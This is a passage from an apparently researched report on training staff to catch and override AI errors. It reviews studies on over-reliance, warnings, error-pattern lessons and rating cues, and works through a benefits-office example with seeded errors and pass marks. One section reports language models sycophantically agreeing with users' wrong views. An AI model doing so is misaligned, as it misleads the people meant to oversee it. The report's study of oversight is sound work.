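One possible explanation is that the pupils learned nothing new about ChatGPT's limitations. Those who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they rated their progress on its limitations barely higher than the control group did. Puppart and Aru think the pupils may already have known about them. The text didn't make pupils take longer to decide, either. Pupils who took longer rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the correct ones, so extra thought doesn't seem to have made them better at telling the two apart. But the trial had fewer than 20 pupils in each group and gave each pupil only four wrong answers to judge, so it could have missed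 a real improvement in d.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people read a short warning that a model is less accurate on data unlike what it has seen before. The warning significantly reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it described a kind of case to be careful about, whereas a general list of ChatGPT's faults could apply to any answer. Puppart and Aru also cite a study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and the rejection of good advice. These experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from a chatbot they know.

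A longer lesson with practical exercises had more effect. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-hour workshop at a French middle school for pupils in the equivalent of grades 8 and 9. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot.

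Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, so its answer was likely to be generic or incomplete. The researchers didn't tell the pupils this. Rejecting a poor prompt is roughly like overriding a wrong output.

| Trial | Group | Wrong answers or poor prompts rejected | Correct answers or good prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Introduction only | 44% | 19% |
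| Puppart and Aru | Full text | 51% | 37% |
| Clerc and colleagues | No workshop | 33% | 21% |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop | 49% | 26% |

After the workshop, pupils rejected more of the poor prompts, but their rejection of good prompts did not clearly change. When they accepted a poor prompt, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was right. Their final answers scored modestly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3. The two groups did not clearly differ on a separate statistical measure of how well they told good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop mainly helped pupils to act on problems they noticed.

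The pupils' self-ratings did not match their behaviour. They completed a questionnaire about attitudes to AI, which also asked whether they knew ChatGPT's limits. Their scores showed no reliable change on any of its six scales after the workshop, and had a correlation of 0.01 with performance on the science problems. An employer who judged such a course by a feedback form would probably conclude that it had achieved nothing.

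The school's timetable, rather than randomisation, determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and if they were mostly weaker pupils, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. Pupils also received both an explanation of language models and practice in questioning them, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Since Puppart and Aru's pupils got an explanation without practice and became less selective, the practice may well have been more useful.

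### Warnings and calls for distrust

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) tested a short warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each participant discussed a political question with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change the participant's mind. Some first read a few sentences warning that language models sometimes make mistakes, can follow instructions to persuade, and may present one side of an issue. The comparison group did not.

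The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48%. The effect was small in absolute terms, because people who got no warning moved by only about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling some participants which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference beyond the general warning.

These experiments can't be used to calculate d or f, because political attitudes can't be marked right or wrong. The chatbot also tried to persuade every participant. Without a group that talked to an accurate and balanced chatbot, the experiments can't show whether the warning would also have made people ignore good information. People's trust in AI in general did not fall significantly, which is mildly reassuring, but Orchinik and Rand leave testing the warning's effect with accurate AI to future work.

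Peters and Scharlau tested whether distrust helps on a task with right answers. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes the experiment, in which people classified images with advice from an AI whose quality the researchers gradually lowered. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. This would be expected if the instruction raised f along with d.

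The two results can both be right. Scepticism is a good response to a chatbot that is always trying to mislead, because users lose little good advice by doubting it. Most workplace AI systems are right most of the time, so the Peters and Scharlau experiment is the better guide for employers.

Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, studied 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Those who saw a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions were less inclined than the control group to ask it questions in higher-risk situations, but just as willing to use it in lower-risk ones. The study measured stated intentions, though, and deciding whether to ask ChatGPT a question is easier than deciding whether to believe its answer.

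### Training against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. It is a particular problem for oversight because a reviewer who asks a chatbot to check her view may get the same view back and take it as confirmation.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, twice before the training and twice after it. Each time, they ranked the items alone, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final one.

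All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. Of these, 28 then watched a second video with five general tips on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for signs that the AI was merely agreeing with them, and got five tips for reducing sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

After the more specific training, the AI was much less likely to rank a participant's wrong item in the same position as the participant had. But it repeated just as many of their wrong items overall, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate than those of people who got general tips. Some of the improvement may be a statistical accident, because the AI had copied the order of this group's wrong items more closely at the start, which left more room for improvement.

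The trial does not report d or f, but it shows why a reviewer can struggle to detect some errors. Participants' first rankings contained an average of 2.2 items that didn't belong, and the AI recommended more such items when the rankings contained more of them. People who supplied an error are poorly placed to notice it in the output, as with the police officers who use VioGén. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training in prompting may not be enough and that the systems need to change.

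### Teaching people where one system fails

People learn from system-specific training which outputs to distrust, but after general lessons they have to work this out for themselves. The difficulty is finding a system's weak points and describing them in a way people can use.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this work. Their method produces a set of short lessons for people to take before they start using a system:

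1. **Record what people do now.** People carry out the task alone, and then with the AI but without training. For each case, the researchers note whether the AI was right, whether the person alone was right and whether people relied on the AI.
2. **Group similar cases.** Software turns each image or question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
3. **Search for useful regions.** An algorithm looks for clusters of cases in which a single rule, either "use the AI's answer" or "ignore it", would lead to fewer errors than people's existing habits. Each cluster must be neither too small nor too large, and the same rule must suit most of the cases in it.
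4. **Describe each region.** A language model reads 15 examples from inside the region and 5 from outside, and writes a description. The software then finds a case outside the region that fits the description and one inside that doesn't, and asks for a better version. It repeats this several times.
5. **Teach and test.** For each region, the trainee judges one example with the AI's answer on screen and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the rule, the success rates of people and the AI, and more examples. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

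The description step matters because a first attempt is often too broad. One region consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The language model first described it as highways at night in various weather. It left out that the highways were empty because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. A photograph of a busy city street at night exposed the omission.

In the third step, the algorithm calculates the gain from a rule as

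gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule

Suppose that a region contains 200 photographs, and that people usually accept the AI's answers there and get 70 wrong. If they would get only 50 wrong without the AI, the rule "ignore it" has a gain of 20. If they would get 90 wrong without it, they should keep using it, even though it is often mistaken. The lessons therefore teach people where their own judgement is better than the AI's, and so where overriding it is worthwhile.

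Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on paid online participants. In one task, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from a car, with help from an AI. The AI alone was right 78% of the time, and people alone 72%. Those who took the lessons were 5.2% more accurate with the AI than those who got no training. This figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from a higher d and how much from a lower f.

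In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, and the lessons had no effect. Showing the rules next to the AI's answers, without lessons, made people less accurate. A rule on the screen may not help someone much if they don't know where it came from or have no reason to believe it.

Some descriptions of an AI's limits are also much easier to use than others. Before the lessons, participants in the traffic-light task saw a card listing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of photograph. The AI was right 90% of the time when there were more than five traffic lights, 86% when there were none and 62% when there were between one and four. The 62% figure is important, but participants couldn't apply it directly because they were still trying to decide whether there was a traffic light. "Daytime" and "no cars" are better categories for a reviewer because anyone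 can see whether they apply.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examined why this kind of teaching falls short for language models. People improved almost only on subjects that the lessons had named outright. They seem to have been able to apply a rule about a named subject, but struggled to judge whether a vaguer description fitted the question in front of them. A team that had tried an earlier version of Mozannar's method found a similar problem when it asked participants to describe the AI's weak regions in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and those who did performed significantly better.

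The same work proposes a different measure of success, error predictability, which is how well people can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong, whatever they do next. This is useful because Steyvers and colleagues found that some people who notice a weak answer can't improve it. Measured by accuracy, the lesson would seem to have failed for them. At work, though, they could pass the case to a colleague who can fix the answer.

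### Practice with failures

Trainees can also learn about a system's failures by encountering them, for instance on the kind of simulator that Bainbridge recommended. In an experiment that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked more of the information they needed to verify its diagnoses, but they still didn't check everything. Checking is a step before overriding, and with so few people, the experiment provided little evidence about how often they would go on to reject a wrong diagnosis.

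Seeing an AI fail can make people wary without teaching them where it fails. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people used an AI diagram generator less after seeing it make more errors, but whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. Participants seem to have treated an error mostly as a sign of the generator's overall quality. A training session that shows staff twenty mistakes in no particular order might have the same effect, raising f as well as d.

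Feedback on every case has a similar drawback. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 written cases with advice from a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Their trust rose and fell during the session and affected how they treated the next piece of advice. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These acceptance and rejection rates cover only cases in which the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's, so they are not comparable with the values of d and f from other experiments.

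As the doctors gained experience, how often they followed both good and bad advice rose or fell with their latest impression of the AI, and they did not get steadily better at telling the two apart. Practice probably needs to come with an explanation of what the AI's failures have in common, as in Mozannar's lessons, where each example leads to a rule about similar cases.

### A rating beside the advice

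People have to remember less when they get help at the moment of decision. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an aid of this kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, after an earlier trial by the same research group had shown that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. To join the new trial, participants needed to have had at least ten hours of training in using ChatGPT or a similar model.

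The researchers randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups. All of them assessed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues:

- a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how far to trust it in general;
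- a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Qazi and colleagues report that the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, the errors had lowered scores by 14 points. If they lowered scores as much this time, the cues recovered about half of the loss, though the interval ranges from a tenth of it to nearly all.

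The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six patients. If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, the physicians did about 15 points better on those. But green lights may also have encouraged them to accept sound advice they would otherwise have doubted. The overall score combines these effects, so the trial gives neither d nor f. In principle the traffic light could improve both rates because, unlike a general warning, it shows the physician which advice to doubt.

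The trial also tested the two cues together, so either could have produced most of the effect, though the traffic light seems more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a benchmark figure, such as 85% accuracy on a standard test, means much to ordinary users. A high figure may even make wrong advice more persuasive, as it did in Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment.

With a traffic light, the physician no longer needs to know where ChatGPT tends to fail, because the other models have rated its answer. The aid partly replaces understanding, and it helps only as long as the rating is good. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 40 of them without an aid. Suppose that with one, they catch 70% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because a green light reassures them.

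| Errors that the aid marks red | Caught among the red | Caught among the green | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| 30 of 100 | 21 | 14 | 35 |

The first aid raises d from 40% to 60%. The second lowers it to 35%, so the reviewers would do better with no rating.

The errors in the trial were probably easier for the rating to flag than those in a hospital would be. The researchers had inserted them, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes and could presumably spot many of them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the case is more likely to be one that other language models also find hard, so they might agree with the wrong diagnosis and give it a green light. Agreement between two verdicts gave similar false reassurance in the used-car experiment.

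Relying on such an aid could also weaken the skill a reviewer needs when the aid fails. MIT Media Lab raises this concern about AI tools for detecting misinformation, which may help people answer correctly while using them but leave them worse at judging by themselves. The physicians used the traffic light for only six cases, too few to reveal any such loss.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

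Another approach asks people to reach their own decision before they see the AI's, without giving them any extra information. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this among the main ways researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance, along with delaying the advice. It also notes that explanations of the AI's answer do not reduce over-reliance by themselves.

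Having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the AI's protects their independent judgement. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, people's judgement was worse when they saw wrong advice first. A written answer also gives reviewers an obvious reason to look again when the AI's answer is different.

Holding on to a first answer can cause errors when the AI is right. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which software's suggested diagnoses significantly improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Deciding first may therefore raise f along with d. It could suit a system whose errors are serious and fairly common, but could be a poor choice for one that is nearly always right and far more accurate than its users.

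It also takes time, because the person does the whole job before seeing the AI's answer. For a recruiter with 10,000 applications, that would remove most of the reason for using the software.

The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study decided first in every case and still accepted some wrong advice, so the researchers tested further aids. They also ran the study with lay people answering science questions. When a participant's trust in the AI was high, the AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy. Among the lay people, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision also helped. When trust was low, an explanation supporting the AI's answer made people less likely to reject correct advice.

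Participants who saw the arguments against the AI's answer in every case benefited less, and in one version of the task they did worse than people who never saw them. People may stop reading a message that always appears. The adjustment also depended on participants reporting their trust after every case, which few employees would put up with, and the researchers could not reliably work out a person's trust from their behaviour alone. The figures come from groups of 20 doctors or 30 lay people, and from cases where the participant and the AI had disagreed.

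### Which approach has the best support

The traffic light has the strongest evidence from a single trial, because that trial randomly assigned professionals, put errors in the advice and found a clear overall gain. But as an aid, it does not make staff better at finding errors when the rating is missing or wrong. The main doubt is whether it would work on errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, which a hospital could not safely assume.

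The evidence favours training that includes practice and tells people which cases to doubt. Mozannar's lessons did both and improved accuracy on one of two tasks. The French workshop taught general content, but its pupils also practised judging real answers. They became better at questioning poor prompts without clearly rejecting more good ones. General explanation without practice has the weakest support. The Estonian pupils who read about ChatGPT's faults mainly became more likely to reject its correct answers, and urging people to distrust AI worked no better.

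That ranking rests on comparisons between trials with different people and tasks. Koyuturk and colleagues directly compared general tips with training about a particular failure, and the final rankings were equally accurate with either. Much could also depend on how well people already know the subject. A claims handler can learn from a system-specific lesson which claims to check, but she needs to know insurance to tell whether the output is wrong.

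These trials provide little evidence about staff at work. Most participants were pupils or members of online panels, and the doctors assessed fictitious patients. Nobody took a lesson about a system their own employer used and then returned to a full caseload. The longest reported gap between lesson and test was two days, at the French school. A warehouse or benefits office would need the effect to last for months, even though most outputs would be correct and each uneventful week would give staff another reason to stop checking.

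Lessons about one system can also go out of date before people forget them. Mozannar's participants learned which questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, but that knowledge would be little use to anyone working with a current model. If a vendor's update fixes an old weakness and creates a new one, staff who remember their training will override correct outputs where the system has improved and accept wrong ones where it has got worse.

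## Designing training for override and checking that it works

An employer that wants to train staff to override its AI has to build a programme from parts that researchers have tested separately, and use its own judgement where there is no research to draw on.

An imaginary benefits office uses an AI tool to compare the income claimants declare with payroll data and flag claims that seem to understate it. The office holds payment on a flagged claim until a caseworker reviews it. She can accept the flag, which starts a formal enquiry, or override it, which releases the money. Eight caseworkers review 1,600 flags a month between them.

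| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Collect the tool's known errors | Judgement |
| Teach patterns of error | Evidence from online participants, on one task out of two |
| Practise with feedback and explanation | Evidence from pupils and small experiments |
| Set pass marks for d and f | Arithmetic for the minimum, judgement for the margin above it |
| Give reviewers time, information and authority | Evidence from records, which don't show the size of the effect |
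| Plant errors in live work | Evidence from airports, and judgement that it carries over to claims |
| Retest after updates | Judgement |

### From known errors to patterns

The vendor should have results from testing the tool on claims with known answers. The office can also use successful appeals and its log of overrides, which ICO guidance says should include the reason for each override. All these sources leave out some errors, and the vendor may have tested the tool on a different population.

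The office therefore also takes 1,000 past flags at random and completes the enquiry on every one, including those that caseworkers released. Experienced staff then decide the same claims without seeing the flags. The office mixes in unflagged claims so that the staff can't guess the tool's answer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 flags turn out to be wrong.

| Type of claim | Flags | Wrong flags | Staff errors without the AI |
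|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant paid every four weeks | 160 | 96 | 16 |
| One-off back pay, explained in a letter on file | 80 | 48 | 8 |
| Self-employed claimant | 120 | 30 | 42 |
| All others | 640 | 26 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 162 |

Only the first two rows are worth teaching as reasons to override. People paid every four weeks get 13 pay packets a year, so one month contains two, and the tool mistakes the second for undeclared income. The tool also cannot read letters. It does fairly badly on self-employed claimants too, but caseworkers do worse, so teaching them to override those flags would add errors. Mozannar and colleagues also compared the performance of people and AI to choose what to teach.

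If caseworkers relied on their own judgement for the two patterns and accepted all the other flags, 80 errors would remain, half as many as staff make without the AI. To get near that figure, they need descriptions of the patterns that they can check on the screen. "Pay dates 28 days apart" is usable, but "complex income" would leave each caseworker to decide what counts as complex.

### Practice cases and pass marks

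The practice set needs both correct and wrong flags from each pattern. In the office's sample, 64 of the 160 flags on people paid every four weeks were correct. If the practice set left those out, caseworkers would learn to release every such claim. After each decision, the trainee sees the right answer and the document that would have settled it. Training trials give some support to combining practice with explanation in this way.

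The test uses fresh cases, so that nobody can pass from memory. It contains 30 wrong flags and 60 correct ones, and the office sets two pass marks:

- a detection rate, d, of at least 50%;
- a false override rate, f, of at most 5%.

When one flag in five is wrong, review breaks even if d, the share of wrong flags that caseworkers override, is four times f, the share of correct flags they override. A caseworker who catches half the wrong flags therefore does more harm than good if she overrides more than 12.5% of the correct ones. But the office also wants caseworkers with the AI to make fewer errors than caseworkers alone. A team that just met both targets would catch 100 of the 200 wrong flags and release 40 of the 800 correctly flagged claims, leaving 140 errors, compared with 162 for caseworkers without the AI. If f were 8%, the team would leave 164 errors, slightly more than caseworkers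 would without the AI.

The 50% is a judgement. An office that thinks leaving a family without money is much worse than overpaying one might accept a higher f in return for a higher d.

### Time, information and authority

A caseworker who passes the test can still miss the AI's errors at work if she has too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on the AI's weak points or on borderline answers. The study examined how people experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so it is better evidence about motivation than about detection.

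The patterns let the office divide its effort in a similar way. Suppose a claim takes 20 minutes to review if it fits a pattern and 5 if it doesn't. Each caseworker gets 200 flags a month, about 48 of which fit a pattern, so she needs nearly 29 hours. If her manager allows 15, she will have to skip some of the work, and she won't have been trained to choose which parts.

The caseworker also needs to see the pay dates and letters on the same screen as the flag, and needs authority to release a payment without a supervisor's approval. The ICO says reviewers should also be able to influence senior decisions. This matters when she notices a new type of error, because correcting her own cases doesn't help people whose claims her colleagues handle.

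Long sessions may be a problem too. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport X-ray screeners whose detection of prohibited items fell after ten minutes when workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on. Reading claims is more varied than screening bags, so caseworkers can probably work for longer, but the office would have to measure its own staff to find out how much longer.

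### How airports test their screeners

A test shows what caseworkers can do when they know they are being tested. To learn whether they catch errors in their routine work, the office can use seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real ones.

Airports have done something similar, called threat image projection, for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported its arrival at US checkpoints. According to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, by the defence contractor QinetiQ, the UK has a regulated system for cabin baggage that QinetiQ helps run.

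The software inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without the fake image; otherwise, a colleague searches the bag. If she misses a fake, the software alerts her.

The version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) in force in the UK in January 2023 forbids giving screeners any hint that a fake image is coming. It also requires the system to keep each screener's results for at least 12 months, and requires regulators to make sure that the images are realistic and up to date.

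*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether screeners' scores on fake images reflect their ability to find real threats. It compared four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million fake images, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher scores on the fakes were more likely to find the real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test.

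But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fakes. A seeded score is therefore better for comparing people, or one month with another, than for estimating how many real errors get through. The benefits office's scores would probably be inflated too if it planted only the kinds of error covered in training, so it should include some that fit neither pattern.

Airport scores also omit false alarms, which the office needs to measure along with hits and misses. The office can estimate f by having a senior colleague check every override, which is much less work than checking every decision. With as many as one in five flags wrong, it could also estimate d by completing the enquiry on a random sample of accepted flags. Seeding becomes more useful as errors get rarer, because a random sample then contains too few of them.

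The tasks also differ, because an X-ray screener searches an image for an object, while a caseworker has to disagree with a recommendation. The airport evidence shows that planted cases can measure vigilance at work, but not that they would measure resistance to an AI's advice equally well. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that human review is meaningful, but it says very little about how to run them.

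### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose that a caseworker catches 18 of 30 seeded errors. Her score is 60%, but she might have done better or worse on another 30. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If she catches a share p of n errors, the interval runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

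| Seeded errors caught | d | 95% interval | Result against a pass mark of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 30 | 30% | 17% to 48% | Fails |
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% | Unclear |
| 21 of 30 | 70% | 52% to 83% | Passes |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% | Passes |

With only 30 errors, any score from 10 to 20 is inconclusive. A small sample also makes the false override rate, f, imprecise. Someone who wrongly releases 3 of 60 correctly flagged claims has an f of 5%, but the interval is roughly 2% to 14%, which includes the 12.5% at which review stops helping.

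If the office seeds 3% of its flags, each caseworker sees 6 seeded flags a month. She would take five months to reach 30 and almost three years to reach 200. The whole team would reach 200 in just over four months. So the office can learn fairly quickly whether its review process works, but for a long time it will know little about any one caseworker beyond whether she is doing very well or very badly.

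Even airports, which have far more data, struggle to measure individual screeners' performance reliably. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 fake images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images per screener. As the screeners' scores rose over the four years, the differences between them shrank and the number of images needed grew. In the last half-year, 324 images were needed, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer than that. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

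### Safeguards and objections

No seeded case may reach a real person. When airport software tests a screener with a false image, it shows the real bag again before anyone clears it. A benefits office could put a false flag on a real claim and reveal it afterwards, but a software fault might then leave someone without rent money, so invented claimants are safer. The seeded claims should carry a hidden marker that makes the payment system reject them, and the software should reveal the test as soon as the caseworker tries to release money, send a letter or phone the claimant. Someone should check each day that every seeded claim has been removed. The office must also exclude these claims from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the AI.

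**Staff trust.** Caseworkers may feel that their employer is trying to trick them, and keeping the whole scheme secret would make that worse. Secrecy isn't necessary, since the screeners in the airport study knew that the system was monitoring them. The office can tell staff how often it plants errors and what it does with the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. An office with 30 observations per person has no statistical basis for doing that, except perhaps for the highest and lowest scores, and would do better to use individual results for coaching.

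When training uses artificial errors, people may learn to recognise what makes them look fake rather than how to spot real mistakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, with 83 screeners and 600 images from an airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the rest of the tray. Buser and colleagues cite the same group's earlier work for a higher figure, one in three. Odd alignment made the threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Without that effect, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

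Fakes looked artificial in about 45% of images of loose items in a tray, compared with 7% of images of bags. A planted error is likely to stand out in a thin file in the same way. The office should copy real errors the tool has made, put them in files with the usual clutter, and change enough details that nobody recognises the claimant.

Six seeded claims would take a caseworker up to two extra hours a month, and writing them is probably more work. The office can save effort by giving the same claim to all eight caseworkers at different times, but they may warn each other. A score based on only a few different claims also depends heavily on how hard those claims are.

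### When the model changes

Suppose an update fixes the problem with four-weekly pay and removes 92 of the 96 wrong flags in that row. Of the 68 flags remaining there, 64 are correct, but caseworkers who remember the old lesson will still doubt them.

After the improvement, the whole office also has 108 wrong flags for every 800 correct ones, so d must be more than seven times f, up from four times, for the review to reduce errors. And d will probably fall, because the errors that disappeared were the ones caseworkers had learned to recognise. If it falls to 30% while f stays at 5%, they will catch about 32 errors and add 40. The review, which reduced errors before the update, will then increase them, although the caseworkers are just as careful.

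How often this happens depends on the vendor, but new models arrive quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks language models by overall capability. In July 2026 it reported that GPT-4 had led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had led for much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the leader had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

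A vendor that builds on language models has frequent reasons to switch models. However, an office doesn't change its software every time a new model takes the lead, and a tool that matches incomes may not use a language model at all. PwC found that many organisations review their human-in-the-loop controls quarterly or less often, though it gives no percentage. At the median pace, the lead changes about twice in the 13 weeks of a quarter.

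A fixed review date is useful as a backstop, but the office should also retest when:

- the vendor changes the model, its instructions, its threshold for flagging or its data;
- the benefit rules or the mix of claimants change;
- the override rate moves sharply and nobody can explain why;
- an appeal or audit uncovers an error that fits no known pattern;
- the team's score on seeded errors falls below the pass mark.

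The office can check a new version before it goes live, and before retesting staff, by running its 1,000 stored claims through it and counting the wrong flags in each row of the table. If the counts have barely changed, the old lessons still apply; otherwise someone has to rewrite the lessons and test the caseworkers again. The contract must require the vendor to announce updates in advance so that the office can run this check.

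Somebody other than the caseworkers should monitor the system's overall results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who correct single outputs from those who watch results in aggregate, for example to notice that the system's accuracy is drifting. A caseworker who sees ten flags a day can't easily tell that the error rate has fallen from 20% to 12%.

### If reviewers cannot reach the pass mark

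Suppose the team still catches 30% of the wrong flags after training, with an f of 5%. Errors fall from 200 to 180. Before blaming the caseworkers, the office should check whether they had the time and documents they needed. If they did, more of the same training is unlikely to solve the problem.

The most effective change may be to use the AI for less. Software can easily find claims with pay dates 28 days apart. The office could remove the flag from those claims and have caseworkers decide them without the AI. Errors would fall from 200 to 120 without any overrides. If a weakness in the AI can be described precisely enough for a computer to recognise the affected claims, the office should usually route those claims around the AI. Training is then needed only for patterns that a computer cannot find, such as the back pay that a letter explains, and for the months before the routing is ready.

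Having a second caseworker review every flag reduces errors only slightly. If two caseworkers with the same rates review each flag independently and either can override it, d rises to 51%, but f nearly doubles to 9.75%. Total errors fall from 180 to 176, for twice the work. It would be better to send a second reader only the 100 overrides, 40 of which are mistaken. A senior colleague who reversed half of the mistaken overrides and 5% of the justified ones would bring the total down to 163, and would read a tenth as many files as a second reader who reviewed every flag.

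Automated checks don't depend on staff paying attention. A program could compare the payroll record with the claimant's bank statement and hold back any flag that the two don't support. Such a check is most useful when it relies on data the AI did not use, because it is then less likely to repeat the AI's mistake.

If none of this works, the office should stop counting human review as a safeguard. It may still keep caseworkers for other reasons, such as explaining decisions to claimants, but it should assume in its risk assessment that every wrong flag takes effect. A UK office would also be wise to treat the decisions as solely automated and offer claimants the legal safeguards that follow. If the resulting error rate is unacceptable, the office has to improve the tool or switch it off. The ICO suggests having a fallback ready, such as returning to manual processing for an agreed period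 while developers fix the fault.

### Where the AI is nearly always right

Routinely overriding a very accurate system can do more harm than good. In this office, that applies to the claims the tool does not flag. If only 1% of those are wrong, caseworkers who catch 50% of errors (d) and wrongly stop 5% of sound claims (f) would stop about ten sound claims for every error they caught. Reviewing those claims would also take time needed for the flagged ones.

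PwC similarly complains that organisations often oversee routine, low-risk decisions but give little scrutiny to decisions that need judgement. The office would do better to pay unflagged claims automatically and review only claims that fit a known weakness, involve unusually large sums or come with a request from the claimant.

This argument depends on the 1% error rate, which somebody has to keep measuring. If an audit of 300 unflagged claims finds 3 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%. The audit also has to compare groups of claimants, which takes even larger samples. Caseworkers should decide the audited claims without seeing the AI's answer. That gives the office an independent check on the tool and the caseworkers the regular unaided practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.
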